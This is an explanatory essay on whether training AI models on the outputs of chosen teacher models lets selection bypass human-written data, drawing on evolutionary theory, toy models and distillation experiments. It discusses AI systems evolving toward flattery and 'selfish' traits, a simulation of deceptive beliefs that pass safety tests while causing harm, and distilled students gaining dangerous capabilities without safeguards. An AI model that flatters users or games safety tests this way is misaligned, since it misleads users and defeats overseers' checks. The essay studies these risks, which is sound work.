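# Training AI Models on the Outputs of Chosen Models: Does It Let Selection Bypass the Human Corpus?

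## What the claim says and the background it needs

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to write from examples of writing. Suppose two models learn from the same web pages, books and computer code, written by many millions of people. The first then learns from sample answers that a few hundred hired writers composed, and the second from sample answers, nearly all of which one earlier model wrote. No single writer had much chance to shape the first model. The second could pick up the earlier model's turns of phrase, its readiness to agree with the user, its pattern of refusals and possibly its values.

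AI developers increasingly train new models on text, reasoning or judgements from older ones, their own or a competitor's. According to an argument that draws on evolutionary theory, this practice could make the character of AI systems change much faster. If a developer picks an older model to write training examples because it did well, its success gives it influence over what later models are like. A broad body of human writing would dilute that influence, but if one model's output replaces much of that writing, selection among models could bypass the human corpus. The argument depends on both technical claims and claims about how companies behave.

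### How models come to write training data

Developers train a language model in two phases. In *pretraining* they feed it text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) a little better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Most of the text has traditionally come from the *human corpus*, the large mixed body of human-written web pages, books and code. The resulting model can continue a legal brief, a forum argument or a recipe, but it doesn't have a very consistent manner of its own.

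*Post-training* is shorter than pre-training and strongly shapes how the model addresses a user, what it declines to do and how it works through a problem. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or let it try many answers and reward the better ones. They typically alternate between this training and testing until the model meets their specification. Paying people to write the examples and rate the answers is slow and expensive, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says synthetic data has made this phase less laborious.

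*Synthetic data* is training text that a model produces. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which a generator (one strong model or several working together) starts from a small amount of real data and produces a large pool of new examples. The model sometimes writes freely and sometimes rewrites a human document. The facts and most of the structure in a reworded encyclopaedia article still come from a person, whereas the model itself supplies the advice when it answers "Should I leave my job?" without a source document.

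*Distillation* means training one model, the *student*, to reproduce the answers, output probabilities or judgements of another, the *teacher*. Developers do it mainly to save money, since a small student can learn much of a large teacher's skill and costs less to run.

Copying answers is the simplest method. The teacher responds to a long list of prompts, and the developer trains the student on the responses as if a person had written them. The responses may include *reasoning traces*, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. The developer needs only ordinary access to the teacher.

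Training a student to copy a teacher's probabilities requires access to more than the teacher's text. At every point in a text, a model computes a probability for each token that might come next. After "The results were", a teacher might give 60 per cent to "promising", 30 to "mixed" and 10 to "poor". An answer sampled from the teacher shows only one of these words, while the probabilities show how likely each one was. Training minimises −Σ p(v) log q(v), summed over all tokens, where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's. The sum is smallest when q equals p. When the student copies answers instead, the sum reduces to −log q(v) for the token the teacher produced. Over very many answers the target is the same, but each answer gives a noisier estimate of it.

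In the third form, the teacher judges candidate answers by ranking or scoring them, and the developer trains the student towards the ones it rates higher. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of Zephyr, a small model whose makers had strong teacher models both write answers and rank them. A teacher that only ranks may contribute no sentences to the student's training text, but its rankings still determine which sentences the student learns to produce. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an association of large AI developers, describes a further step: prompting a strong model to explain its whole method of grading, then training another model on the explanation.

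The essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* gives several reasons why a new model could gain from training on an old model's text. Old outputs can preserve data that is no longer available. They can also contain the results of long computation, which the new model then learns to reach directly. And people add information when they choose among outputs. Picking the best of 1,024 attempts can add as many as ten bits, since 1,024 is two to the tenth power. This selection makes the process more than simple copying, because the new model often trains on a filtered set of the old model's best or most acceptable outputs, and the filter reflects the developer's taste as well as the old model's habits.

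A *successor* is a later model that learns from an earlier one, regardless of who made them, and a chain of successors is a *lineage*. A successor can learn from the earlier model's outputs, from its weights (when a developer starts from the old model's numbers and trains further), or from both. A new version of a product is not necessarily a successor, because a company can train version 4 of its chatbot from scratch on human text and carry over only its engineers' experience from version 3.

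### Selection without genes

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions under which a population evolves by natural selection: its members differ (variation), those differences affect their rates of survival and reproduction (differential success), and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect success (inheritance). These conditions do not require genes, and people have applied them to languages, technologies and firms. In AI, *selection* means that some models influence later models more than others do because of their traits. This definition excludes influence gained by luck, such as when everyone trains on a model's outputs only because of an accident of timing.

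Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI populations are likely to meet all three conditions. He expects variation, with many AI systems rather than a single dominant one, because armies, companies and private users want different things. Inheritance, which he calls retention, can happen in many ways. Developers modify earlier versions, AI systems may imitate their predecessors or create training data for new ones, and even a model built from scratch reuses the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Differential success follows from the market, because companies invest more in their products that sell, and competitors imitate those products. Hendrycks adds that a system can spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful.

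From there Hendrycks concludes that competition will favour "selfish" systems, meaning systems whose behaviour spreads their own traits at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. The claim about bypassing the human corpus does not need that conclusion, since it would hold equally for politeness or frequent use of bulleted lists. But it does depend on how much each generation inherits from the last, which Hendrycks leaves open. His retention condition is satisfied if one generation influences the next in any way at all. A student that took one per cent of its manner from a successful teacher would satisfy it, but selection would then move so slowly that other causes of change would outweigh it.

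In *The Selfish Machine*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that Lewontin's conditions are a bare minimum, which a process can meet to very different degrees. They accept that market competition can meet these conditions, but they think selection weakens because companies borrow from each other so freely that lines of descent become tangled. They also note that GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild, and they compare developers to animal breeders, who decide which individuals reproduce and can breed for docility as easily as for aggression.

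The comparison with breeding has since been disputed. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. Boudry replied that AI remains domesticated. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the three scientists answered that breeding can itself go wrong, because a breeder of complex AI can judge only by outward behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute involved in the work, adds that breeders of animals and plants selected traits that left human control intact, whereas AI developers will probably select for cognitive ability, which may erode that control.

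The bypass argument belongs to the breeder scenario, which involves no escaped programs and no model that wants to reproduce. A developer picks a teacher for qualities the developer can measure, such as test scores or price, and the student may acquire some of the teacher's other qualities in the same training. Breeders also get traits they did not select for along with the ones they did, so the breeding analogy is a weaker objection to the argument than it first seems.

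### Why a shared human corpus would slow things down

Suppose three companies sell chatbots, and the one that flatters its users most sells best. All three then build new models from the human corpus and hire people to write the sample answers. The winner's sales barely affect that material, so all three new models learn from about the same mix of flattery and bluntness as before. The flattering model's lead mostly disappears in the next generation, and selection produces large changes only when gains accumulate from one generation to the next.

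Chosen models can still have some influence on later ones. Managers may notice that flattery sells and ask their writers for more of it, but the trait then passes on through a human decision that could have been different. Chatbot text also leaks onto the web and into the next corpus, where it mixes with everything else. Human writing probably counters selection more on some traits than on others. People have written at length about honesty and cruelty, but very little about how long a chatbot's reply should be or when a program with access to someone's email should stop and ask permission, so the corpus does less to counter selection on those questions. The corpus would also slow a change for the better, if selection happened to favour one, as much as a change for the worse.

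### The bypass argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. Developers choose model-made data for a considerable part of training, above all for the part that settles behaviour.
2. Those data shape the student strongly: on the traits in question, the teacher's output outweighs what the student learned from the human corpus.
3. Developers choose the teachers for their success, whether that means high test scores, many users or large sales.
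4. Therefore the traits that bring success pass on to successors, generation after generation, with little dilution by human writing.

The three premises concern how much model-made text goes into training, how strongly it affects the student, and which models get to supply it. Evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. A developer could have a model reword a trillion tokens of encyclopaedias and leave the student's values almost untouched, while a few thousand sample answers at the end of training might alter its whole manner. A developer could also rely heavily on a teacher picked because its licence allowed it or because it was cheap to run. The teacher's traits would then pass to the student, but the teacher's popularity would not be the reason.

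The conclusion also holds only if the available teachers differ. If every leading model flatters to the same degree, choosing the best-selling one does not select for or against flattery. A trait can also spread without contributing to a model's success. If the model that is best at coding also flatters, developers who train on its outputs to gain its coding ability may get the flattery too.

The argument works differently depending on whose model the teacher is. When a company trains its next model on the outputs of its last one, it has full access to the teacher, including its output probabilities, but it often has little choice, because it may have only one model good enough for the job. Selection then depends mostly on whether the company stays in business and which trial versions it chooses. A company that trains on a rival's outputs may see only text, but it can choose whichever model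 leads the market, and so can every other company. Boudry and Friederich expect this kind of borrowing to weaken selection because it mixes the lineages. For a single trait, though, borrowing could strengthen selection, at least for a time. If all the borrowers train on the same leading model, its habits reach all of them at once. In *Darwin’s LLMs*, the essayist bturtel similarly suggests that traits might spread much faster through training data than through the copying of whole models.

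The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes authorised distillation, which is done within a company or from an open model whose licence permits it, from adversarial distillation, which often breaks the teacher's terms of use. A competitor's open model can therefore be a lawful teacher. Who chose the teacher and why matters for the question of selection, while permission matters only insofar as it limits that choice.

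Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. Published training recipes can show how much model-made text developers use and which models it comes from, and accusations of copying between companies offer evidence about what the recipes leave out. Only experiments can establish how strongly such text affects the models trained on it, because researchers then know the teacher model's traits beforehand and can vary the amount of human writing in the mixture. Records of usage, downloads and model selection offer evidence about whether a model's success leads developers to use it as a teacher. Formal models of inheritance connect the three premises by giving the speed of change that any particular combination would produce.

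If traits are already passing down in this way, released models should resemble the models whose outputs they were probably trained on. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, however, because developers who downloaded the same web pages or hired the same contractors may also produce similar models.

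## Theory: how much selection passes through a mixture of sources

If developers choose successful models as teachers, and students take on some of their teachers' habits, AI systems could still stay close to what training on human writing alone would produce, or they could move far from it within a few generations. Two quantities largely determine which happens. The *selection differential*, S, is the difference between the average trait of the models developers choose as teachers and that of all the models they could have chosen. The *influence weight*, w, is the share of a successor's trait that comes from its chosen teachers. The rest comes from the human corpus.

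The influence weight is not the same as the teachers' share of the training text, and it can differ between traits of the same model. A teacher might almost entirely determine the length of a student's answers but have little effect on what the student knows about medieval history.

### One trait and one corpus

A small model shows how S and w combine. It is an illustration made up for this purpose, and no published study stands behind it. Let d be the distance between the average trait of the current models and the value that the human corpus alone would give. The chosen teachers lie S further out, at d + S. Successors take a share w of their trait from those teachers and a share 1 − w from the corpus, which sits at distance zero, so

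next d = w(d + S).

From one generation to the next, d therefore changes by wS − (1 − w)d. Selection adds wS each generation, while the corpus subtracts (1 − w)d, which is zero at first and grows as the models move away from the corpus. The two terms cancel at d = wS/(1 − w), and the average stays there.

Suppose the trait is flattery, and a model trained only on human writing praises a bad business plan 20 per cent of the time. The chosen teachers do so 4 percentage points more often than the average model, so S is 4 points. The average starts at the human value and moves as follows.

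| Influence weight w | After 1 generation | After 3 | After 10 | Resting point | Flattery at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10S | 0.11S | 0.11S | 0.11S | 20.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.50S | 0.88S | 1.00S | S | 24% |
| 0.9 | 0.90S | 2.44S | 5.86S | 9S | 56% |

After one generation, models with w = 0.9 have moved nine times as far as models with w = 0.1. By the time both reach their resting points, they have moved eighty-one times as far, because each generation at w = 0.9 keeps most of what the last one gained. They also take longer to settle, needing between six and seven generations to cover half the distance. The resting point is very sensitive to w when w is high. It is 5.7S at a weight of 0.85 and 19S at 0.95, so if w is known only to be between those values, the long-run result is uncertain by a factor of more than three.

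Animal breeders multiply S by a trait's heritability to get the gain per generation, and the gains add up because each generation starts from the new average. An AI developer who returns to the human corpus for each new model is more like a breeder who has to cross her herd with the same wild stock every year. The average moves by the full S every time, without settling, only when w = 1 and no human influence on the trait remains. The weight also determines how quickly a trait fades once developers stop selecting for it. After three generations, an eighth of its distance from the human average remains if w is 0.5, and 73 per cent if w is 0.9.

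The illustration makes three assumptions, and each could fail. It treats a student's trait as a weighted average of its sources, though a real student might show no effect from a weak signal and then adopt a habit fully once the signal is strong enough. It holds S constant, which requires new differences between models to keep arising and developers' preferences not to change. It also keeps the corpus fixed, but people who read a lot of chatbot output may begin to write like it, which would shift the zero point.

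S can also arise as a by-product of selection for another trait, as when developers choose a teacher for its coding ability and get its flattery too. If the chosen models are two standard deviations above average at coding, a trait that has a 0.3 correlation with coding skill will be about 0.6 standard deviations above average in those models. This indirect S disappears if the trait stops being correlated with coding skill.

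### Model text that nobody chose

Chatbot text that leaks into the web corpus also influences the successor. Let c be its share of the total influence, and suppose it reflects the average model rather than the most successful ones. It then contributes c × d, the human share falls to 1 − w − c, and the resting point becomes wS/(1 − w − c).

When w is 0.5, raising c from 0 to 0.1 moves the resting point from S to 1.25S, and raising it to 0.3 moves the resting point to 2.5S. When w is 0.1, raising c from 0 to 0.3 moves it only from 0.11S to 0.17S. If developers choose no teachers, w is zero and the average stays at the human value for any c below 1. Unselected model text therefore adds no selection of its own, but it weakens the pull back towards human writing. This moves the average far only where chosen teachers already have a lot of influence.

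It is less clear that web text is unselected. A chatbot with most of the world's users probably writes more of the web than one with few. If the popular models flatter more than the average model, the web text has its own selection differential, S′, and the resting point is (wS + cS′)/(1 − w − c). Popularity would then affect successors even if no developer had picked a teacher. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyses model-written public text mathematically and treats chance and selection separately. Finite sampling alone shrinks the vocabulary, while the theory of selection distinguishes descriptive from normative rules for what gets published.

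### Several teachers at once

A model trained on the outputs of several models blends their traits. Suppose the teachers are unrelated and a trait has variance V among them. If each successor learns equally from n teachers, the variance among successors is V/n. With ten teachers each, the standard deviation among successors is about a third of that among the teachers.

Blending teachers doesn't change their average, so if all ten are above average by S, their mixture is too. But it leaves less variation among the models from which developers choose the next teachers, which makes the next S smaller. The human corpus narrows variation in a similar way. At w = 0.5, a gap of 4 points between two teachers becomes a gap of 2 points between their students.

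In 1867 the Scottish engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin that if offspring are an average of their parents, a rare favourable variant is halved at every cross and soon becomes negligible. Mendel's discovery that genes are inherited whole resolved this objection for biology. Gilestro (2026) argues in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that the objection applies again when developers train a model on the average of several parents' outputs. He shows that a rare habit's expected share in the child is the same whether the child learns from one randomly chosen parent or from the average of all of them. Adding parents makes the habit more likely to be in the mixture, but gives it a proportionally smaller share when it is there.

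Developers can use their teachers in unequal shares. The variance among successors is V divided by the *effective number of teachers*, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. If three teachers supply 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of the influence, the squared shares sum to 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, so the effective number is about 1.85 and the mix keeps 54 per cent of the variance. With three equal teachers, the effective number is 3 and the mix keeps 33 per cent.

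The full variation returns if each developer relies on a single teacher and different developers pick different ones. If they all pick the same model, any remaining differences between successors must come from the developers' own data or from accidents of training. Concentrating on fewer teachers can also raise S. Suppose five models score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a trait that brings success, for an average of 2. A developer who uses only the top model gets an S of 2, while one who blends the top three equally gets an S of 1. Heavy reliance on a market leader thus produces a large initial change in the trait, then leaves little variation to select from until new differences appear.

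An effective number calculated over the whole training set can mislead. A developer might take equal amounts of mathematics from one model, code from a second and conversation from a third. The effective number would be three, but only one model would have shaped how the student talks to people. Gilestro observed the advantage of keeping contributions separate in small language models that he had specialised for different tasks. On hard problems, a model made by averaging the specialists' weights scored 0.41, no better than the best specialist, while a system that sent each question to the right specialist scored 0.50. These results concern combining weights and skills, so they support the point about outputs and manners only by analogy.

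### Diversity can survive while the average moves

Human text also protects a lineage against losing rare knowledge, and surprisingly little can be enough. Gilestro represents a model's knowledge as probabilities over 1,000 items, each standing for a fact, a skill or a way of behaving. In every generation, the child is trained on n items drawn at random from its parent's distribution and m items drawn from real data. Its probabilities are the frequencies in the pooled sample. Rare items disappear when the draw misses them. Biologists call this random change *drift*, and the procedure matches their standard model of it, the Wright-Fisher process. Adding real data corresponds to immigration, which brings lost variants back.

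Gilestro measures diversity as the probability that two random draws differ. With no real data, diversity shrinks by a fraction 1/n in each generation, where n is the size of the training set. With m real samples per generation, it settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of the real data's diversity, as long as m is small beside n. The training set's size drops out of the formula because a larger sample weakens drift, as luck averages out, but shrinks the real data's share at the same rate. One real sample per generation keeps two thirds of the diversity and ten keep 95 per cent, whether the child learns from 200 inherited samples or 2 million.

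Keeping one particular rare item is harder. If it appears once in 10,000 real samples, keeping it requires about 10,000 real samples in each generation, and even then it has only a 63 per cent chance of appearing in any one batch. Trained networks also follow the formula only loosely. An image generator needed about 10 per cent real data where the formula implied 5 per cent.

A handful of human documents will not necessarily limit selection. Gilestro's core model leaves selection out. A larger training set weakens drift but not a developer's preference for one kind of teacher, so the cancellation that makes the number of human documents decisive no longer occurs. If influence matches share, the trait in the earlier illustration settles at 20S with ten real samples among 200 chosen ones. With ten among 2 million, it settles at 200,000S, so in practice the trait goes as far as it can. Diversity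 under drift alone would be about the same in both cases.

The difference is easier to see with a habit that is either present or absent. Suppose 10 per cent of human answers open with a compliment, and the choice of teachers doubles the odds of a compliment in each generation. If human text supplies half of the influence, compliments settle at 25 per cent of answers. If it supplies 5 per cent, they settle at 91 per cent. In the second case, the chance that two random answers differ in this respect is 16 per cent, compared with 18 per cent in human text, because a population with 91 per cent compliments is almost as mixed as one with 10 per cent. A developer who monitored only diversity would therefore miss the increase in compliments.

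Gilestro added selection to one experiment with language models, in which three lineages each learned six skills over six generations. After every generation, he replaced the lowest-scoring lineage with a copy of the highest-scoring one. Average accuracy rose sooner with selection but finished only slightly higher, at 0.804 against 0.796 without it. Every lineage eventually received all six skills, so the shared curriculum limited what selection could add, much as a shared human corpus would.

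### Copying need not be faithful

Models may learn from each other too inaccurately for selection to accumulate, because a student sees only a sample of its teacher's behaviour and sometimes generalises wrongly from it. Anthropologists have had the same dispute about human culture. Dan Sperber, Scott Atran and Pascal Boyer argued that people reconstruct ideas from what others say and do rather than copy them, with so much error and distortion that selection among ideas should have little effect. *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (Henrich and Boyd, 2002) accepts this description for the sake of argument and uses three mathematical models to show that selection need not be weak as a result.

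In one of these models, people can hold either of two beliefs. Each learner observes ten others, misreads each of them with probability 0.2, and adopts whichever belief seems more common. When everyone holds the same belief, only about 2 per cent of learners end up with the wrong one, a tenth of the rate at which they misread individuals. Henrich and Boyd then let learners pay more attention to successful people and made the holders of one belief twice as successful. That belief spread despite the errors. But they add that the majority rule leaves some error, so selection must be roughly as strong as that error to overcome it, whereas genes are copied so accurately that even tiny advantages accumulate.

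The learners in this model draw on many sources without blending them. A majority vote among ten people yields one belief or the other. By contrast, a student model that learns to reproduce the pooled answers of ten teachers blends them. A developer who discards every answer on which most of the teachers disagree is much closer to Henrich and Boyd's majority rule. Such a filter would remove copying errors but would also favour whatever is already common, and could block a new trait as easily as preserve an old one.

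Henrich and Boyd also modelled a skill that varies continuously. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. The most likely result falls short of that person's skill by α, and learners' results vary randomly around that point with a spread of β. The average skill then changes by −α + β(0.577 + ln N) per generation, where N is the number of learners. Average skill rises with at least 12 learners if α is three times β, and with at least 84 if α is five times β. Greater spread speeds up progress because the next generation copies whoever happened to do best. Developers who train many trial versions of a model and keep one are in a similar position, so noisy copying could even help selection if they can tell which version is best on the trait they care about.

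Their analysis of a strong pull towards fixed points is the most relevant to the human corpus. In a simulated population of 200, each learner's idea moved halfway towards one of two "attractors" in every generation, while selection gave people at the upper attractor an advantage of only 5 per cent. The strong pull soon gathered everyone near one attractor or the other, and the weak selection then determined which one prevailed. In the flattery illustration, the corpus has a single resting value, so a strong pull means little change. But human writing contains many manners, from the deferential shop assistant's to the blunt reviewer's. If training draws a model towards the nearest of these rather than towards their average, selection might still move models from one manner to another, even with a large human share.

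### Choosing among answers

Selection can also act within a single lineage, on individual outputs. Some image generators offer four pictures for each request and let the user pick one. If the picked pictures go into the next training set, that set reflects the users' taste. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when this process is repeated.

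In Ferbach and colleagues' setup, a user sees K outputs and picks output x with probability proportional to e^r(x), where the reward r(x) measures how much the user likes x. The next model learns from a mixture of these curated outputs and a fixed reference, which may be real data. If the curated outputs have weight λ and the reference has weight 1, the curated outputs make up λ/(1 + λ) of the mixture. They assume that the trained model can reproduce any mixture perfectly, so this fraction corresponds exactly to w.

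Without reference data, the average of e^r rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The more the outputs differ in reward, the faster the model improves by the users' standard. Eventually all outputs have the highest reward that the first model could reach, and the variance is zero. The assumption of a constant S fails here because selection removes the variation it acts on.

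Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common post-training method, rewards a model for answers that people prefer and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. Ferbach and colleagues found that when K is very large, t rounds of picking and retraining produce exactly the same model as this method does with the penalty set to 1/t. Each further round therefore lets the model move further from the original, as a lower penalty would, though nobody has specified a reward or a penalty.

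Adding reference data slows this process but does not cancel it. If the initial outputs differ in reward, the average of e^r stays above its starting value in every later generation. If λ is less than 1/(K − 1), or equivalently w is less than 1/K, the proof also limits how far the model can move from the reference. One round of picking can make an output at most K times as common, so the gains die away when less than 1/K of the mixture is curated. With four pictures per request, the limit holds while curated outputs make up less than a quarter of the mixture. At 10 per cent, no output can become more than one and a half times as common as it was in the reference. At a quarter or more, the proof no longer guarantees a limit, although the model's movement may still be limited.

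The accompanying experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When Ferbach and colleagues rewarded images that looked like aeroplanes and retrained the model only on the selected images, it produced almost only aeroplanes after ten rounds. In another test, they rewarded images that a classifier could label with confidence, whatever the label. Some classes grew at the expense of others, although the reward did not specify any class. When two thirds of the training images were real, the classes stayed roughly even, and the average reward rose and then levelled off. The real images limited the side effect but left part of the intended effect in place. This was a small image model that learned from its own outputs, so the result shows that the mechanism can work but cannot be used to estimate w for a language model with an outside teacher.

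Later work relaxes the assumption that users' taste is stable and well meant. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) examines curators who deliberately pick against the general preference. Real data pulled the outputs back towards the real distribution, but a limited amount did not defend against the attack. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), preferences change together with the model, which changes where the process converges and adds a risk that preferences drift. Users who get used to flattery might come to expect more of it, and then S would not shrink as Ferbach and colleagues' theorem implies. Gilestro simulated an extreme version in which agents were scored only on how much they agreed with one another, and they converged on a confident but wrong consensus.

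### Models of evolution that take inheritance for granted

Two papers from 2026 treat whole AI models as members of an evolving population. Both assume the inheritance that the bypass argument needs to establish, so they do not settle the argument in its favour.

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, asks which states of the world a language model learns to distinguish. One of his propositions, which is more a definition than a discovery, states that a population of models is Darwinian if descendants inherit substantial structure from their parents, if lineages vary as a result, and if success in use makes a model more likely to serve as a parent. Inherited structure is defined broadly and can include architecture, training recipe and dataset as well as weights. A successor trained on the same human corpus as its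 parent would therefore have inherited a dataset, even though the parent's outputs might have had no effect on its manner.

A further proposition gives specific equations for the population. It requires stronger conditions, namely that developers choose parents in proportion to their fitness and that offspring inherit the parent's internal distinctions apart from random changes. In experiments with very small transformers, selection produced a weak but persistent pressure towards lower error, and the fluctuations matched the equations. Dalla Riva notes that this confirms the mathematics for a population built to satisfy its conditions, and considers those conditions more plausible in such laboratory populations than in the commercial market.

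His distinction between two pressures is more useful here. Next-word prediction determines what a model learns from its corpus, while benchmarks, users and sales determine which models developers keep and build on. Whether a long proof is valid may barely affect next-word statistics but matter a great deal to an evaluator. The corpus has little influence on such traits, or on the length of a chatbot's replies. This is a theoretical reason to expect w to vary widely from trait to trait.

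*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates models as collections of beliefs. Each belief has a score on a safety test and a true value to the world, and a *deceptive* belief scores well but does harm. Models that score better have more offspring. In the simplest version, about 35 per cent of beliefs in the final population were deceptive when test scores had no correlation with true value, and none were when the correlation was perfect. How strongly the test determined reproduction had little effect on the final population in that version. The quality of the test mattered much more, which is useful to know when selecting teacher models by benchmark.

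But in that version every child is an exact copy of its parent. In the flattery illustration's terms, w is 1 and there is no human corpus to pull the population back. Other versions add mutation, which replaces some of a child's beliefs with random ones from the full pool of possible beliefs. This pool is the closest thing in the simulation to a body of human writing, and it did not weaken selection. Under the strongest selection that Eicher tested with mutation, the average test score was 0.96, compared with 0.70 without mutation, because the pool kept supplying new beliefs to choose from. Those gains lasted because each new belief passed in full to the next generation unless another mutation removed it. If each child took only a tenth of its manner from its parent, most of the gain would disappear before developers next chose a teacher.

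## Experiments: what a student model takes over from its teacher

An experiment can estimate the influence weight w if it compares at least two teachers. If a student writes longer answers after training on a wordy teacher's text, the cause may be the teacher's wordiness, or it may be the extra training, regardless of who wrote the examples. To tell which, researchers need two teachers that differ in the trait and two copies of the same student, one trained on each teacher's text. The difference between the trained copies, divided by the difference between the teachers, estimates w.

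Suppose one teacher flatters in 20 per cent of its answers and the other in 30 per cent. If the two copies end up at 24 and 28 per cent, w is 0.4. If both end up at 40 per cent, w is zero. Flattery has then risen a lot, but selecting among teachers cannot affect how much the copies flatter.

Most of the experiments use *fine-tuning*, which continues the training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. University groups can afford it, and it lets them change the teacher while keeping everything else the same.

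### Changes that do not follow the teacher

In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) used the term *passive inheritance* for what a student picks up from a teacher's outputs when nobody has chosen those outputs for that property. The students were two sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, a larger model from Mistral. Mixtral and the smaller LLaMA 2 also served as teachers, which made six pairings, including two in which a model learned from its own answers. The teachers answered 52,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca, a public collection. Shimabucoro and colleagues then measured more than 26 properties of the students, including answer length, vocabulary, social stereotypes, toxicity and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right).

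These models are now several generations old, so the individual scores are of historical interest. The crossed pairings are still useful because they allow the comparison between teachers needed to estimate w.

The students' general ability hardly changed, but several of the other properties changed a lot. When the larger LLaMA 2 learned from the smaller one, its score for stereotypes about disability rose from 7.71 to 13.88 per cent. Mixtral's overall stereotype profile shifted by up to 36 per cent after it learned from LLaMA 2. But some students' stereotype scores moved away from their teacher's, falling even though the teacher's score was higher.

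Answers more than doubled in length both when the smaller LLaMA 2 learned from Mixtral and when Mixtral learned from the smaller LLaMA 2. Training on its own answers made each model slightly briefer. One of the two models must have been wordier to begin with, and it became much wordier after learning from the terser one. Training on another model's text seems to have lengthened the student's answers however long the other model's own answers were. A developer who chose teachers for their brevity therefore could not have counted on getting brief students.

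Toxicity rose by at least 8 per cent in five of the six pairings, and the largest increase was 40 per cent, when Mixtral learned from LLaMA 2. In two of the six pairings a model learned from its own answers, so at least one model became more toxic this way, and it can hardly have inherited that increase. Shimabucoro and colleagues point to earlier work in which fine-tuning on purely helpful examples made models more harmful, perhaps because the models forgot part of their safety training. If that explanation is right, each generation would be a little less safe whichever teacher won the market, so selection would not be the cause, and developers would have to restore the lost safety each time.

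### Judgement passes on more reliably

The same experiments give much better evidence of inheritance in how the students judge other models' answers. Shimabucoro and colleagues showed each model pairs of answers and asked which was better. They recorded how often it chose the same answer as a human, and how often it preferred answers from models in the Mixtral or LLaMA 2 family.

Before fine-tuning, LLaMA 2 agreed with people on 51.9 per cent of the pairs and Mixtral on 67.3 per cent, a difference of 15.4 points. One copy of LLaMA 2 was then fine-tuned on LLaMA 2's own answers and agreed with people on 50.4 per cent of the pairs, while another was fine-tuned on Mixtral's answers and agreed on 56.5 per cent. The copies differ by 6.1 points, which makes w about 0.39. The rest of this table comes from the same arithmetic on the other published scores.

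| How the model judges | Difference between teachers (points) | Difference between LLaMA 2 students | Implied w | Difference between Mixtral students | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 15.4 | 6.1 | 0.39 | 10.7 | 0.70 |
| Preference for Mixtral-family answers | 6.2 | 2.7 | 0.43 | 4.4 | 0.71 |
| Preference for LLaMA 2-family answers | 7.6 | 4.1 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.67 |

All six estimates have the expected sign, and they lie fairly close together for each student. They are not independent, because a model that prefers Mixtral's answers more often will usually prefer LLaMA 2's less often. They also compare the teacher's influence with that of the student's earlier training, whereas the flattery illustration compares it with that of the human corpus. If the corpus limited the teacher's influence about as much as that earlier training did, the average in the illustration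 would settle between roughly 0.6S and 2.4S. That shift would be noticeable, but much smaller than the one a weight of 0.95 would produce.

Developers also use models to rank training answers, so a student that has picked up its teacher's preferences could pass them on to a third model that never saw the teacher's text. Inheriting the judgement of a weaker model, LLaMA 2, also made Mixtral worse, lowering its agreement with people by almost ten points.

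### Choosing the examples as well as the teacher

A developer can also select among a teacher's answers. In the method Shimabucoro and colleagues call *active inheritance*, one or more models write several answers to each prompt, a program scores each answer for some property, and the student trains only on the one with the best score. The property can be anything a program can compute from the text, such as the number of different words, so the developer needs no separate model of human taste.

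The students' answers became up to 116 per cent longer when the developers selected for length, and their lexical diversity rose by up to 43 per cent when they selected for that. The length result is weaker evidence for the effect of selection, because answers also more than doubled in length in some of the passive pairings. Toxicity is a better test because it rose in most of the passive pairings but fell by up to 40 per cent when the developers picked the least toxic candidates.

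The choice of examples can therefore outweigh the choice of teacher. If a teacher flatters in 24 per cent of its answers and writes four candidates for each prompt, with flattery occurring independently in each, all four will flatter only 0.3 per cent of the time. A developer who always takes the least flattering candidate would then remove nearly all the flattery, while one who lets the flattered users pick their favourite could end up with flattery in as many as 67 per cent of the examples. Both effects would be weaker in practice, because some questions lead to flattery every time and real candidates are therefore not independent.

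Screening a teacher's outputs weakens the bypass argument for traits that developers measure and care about, because it can keep a popular teacher's bad habit from reaching the student. Screening has no effect on traits that nobody measures, unless they tend to accompany the property that developers select for, in which case it makes them more common.

### Capability without the safeguards

Developers usually distil a model because they want its skill. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own models others copy, have said the most about what else passes to the student.

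According to Anthropic's own research, cited in its September 2026 threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a student can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning ability, which affects performance on nearly every task. The report also states that the safeguards on Anthropic's model Claude do not transfer when an unauthorised laboratory distils it.

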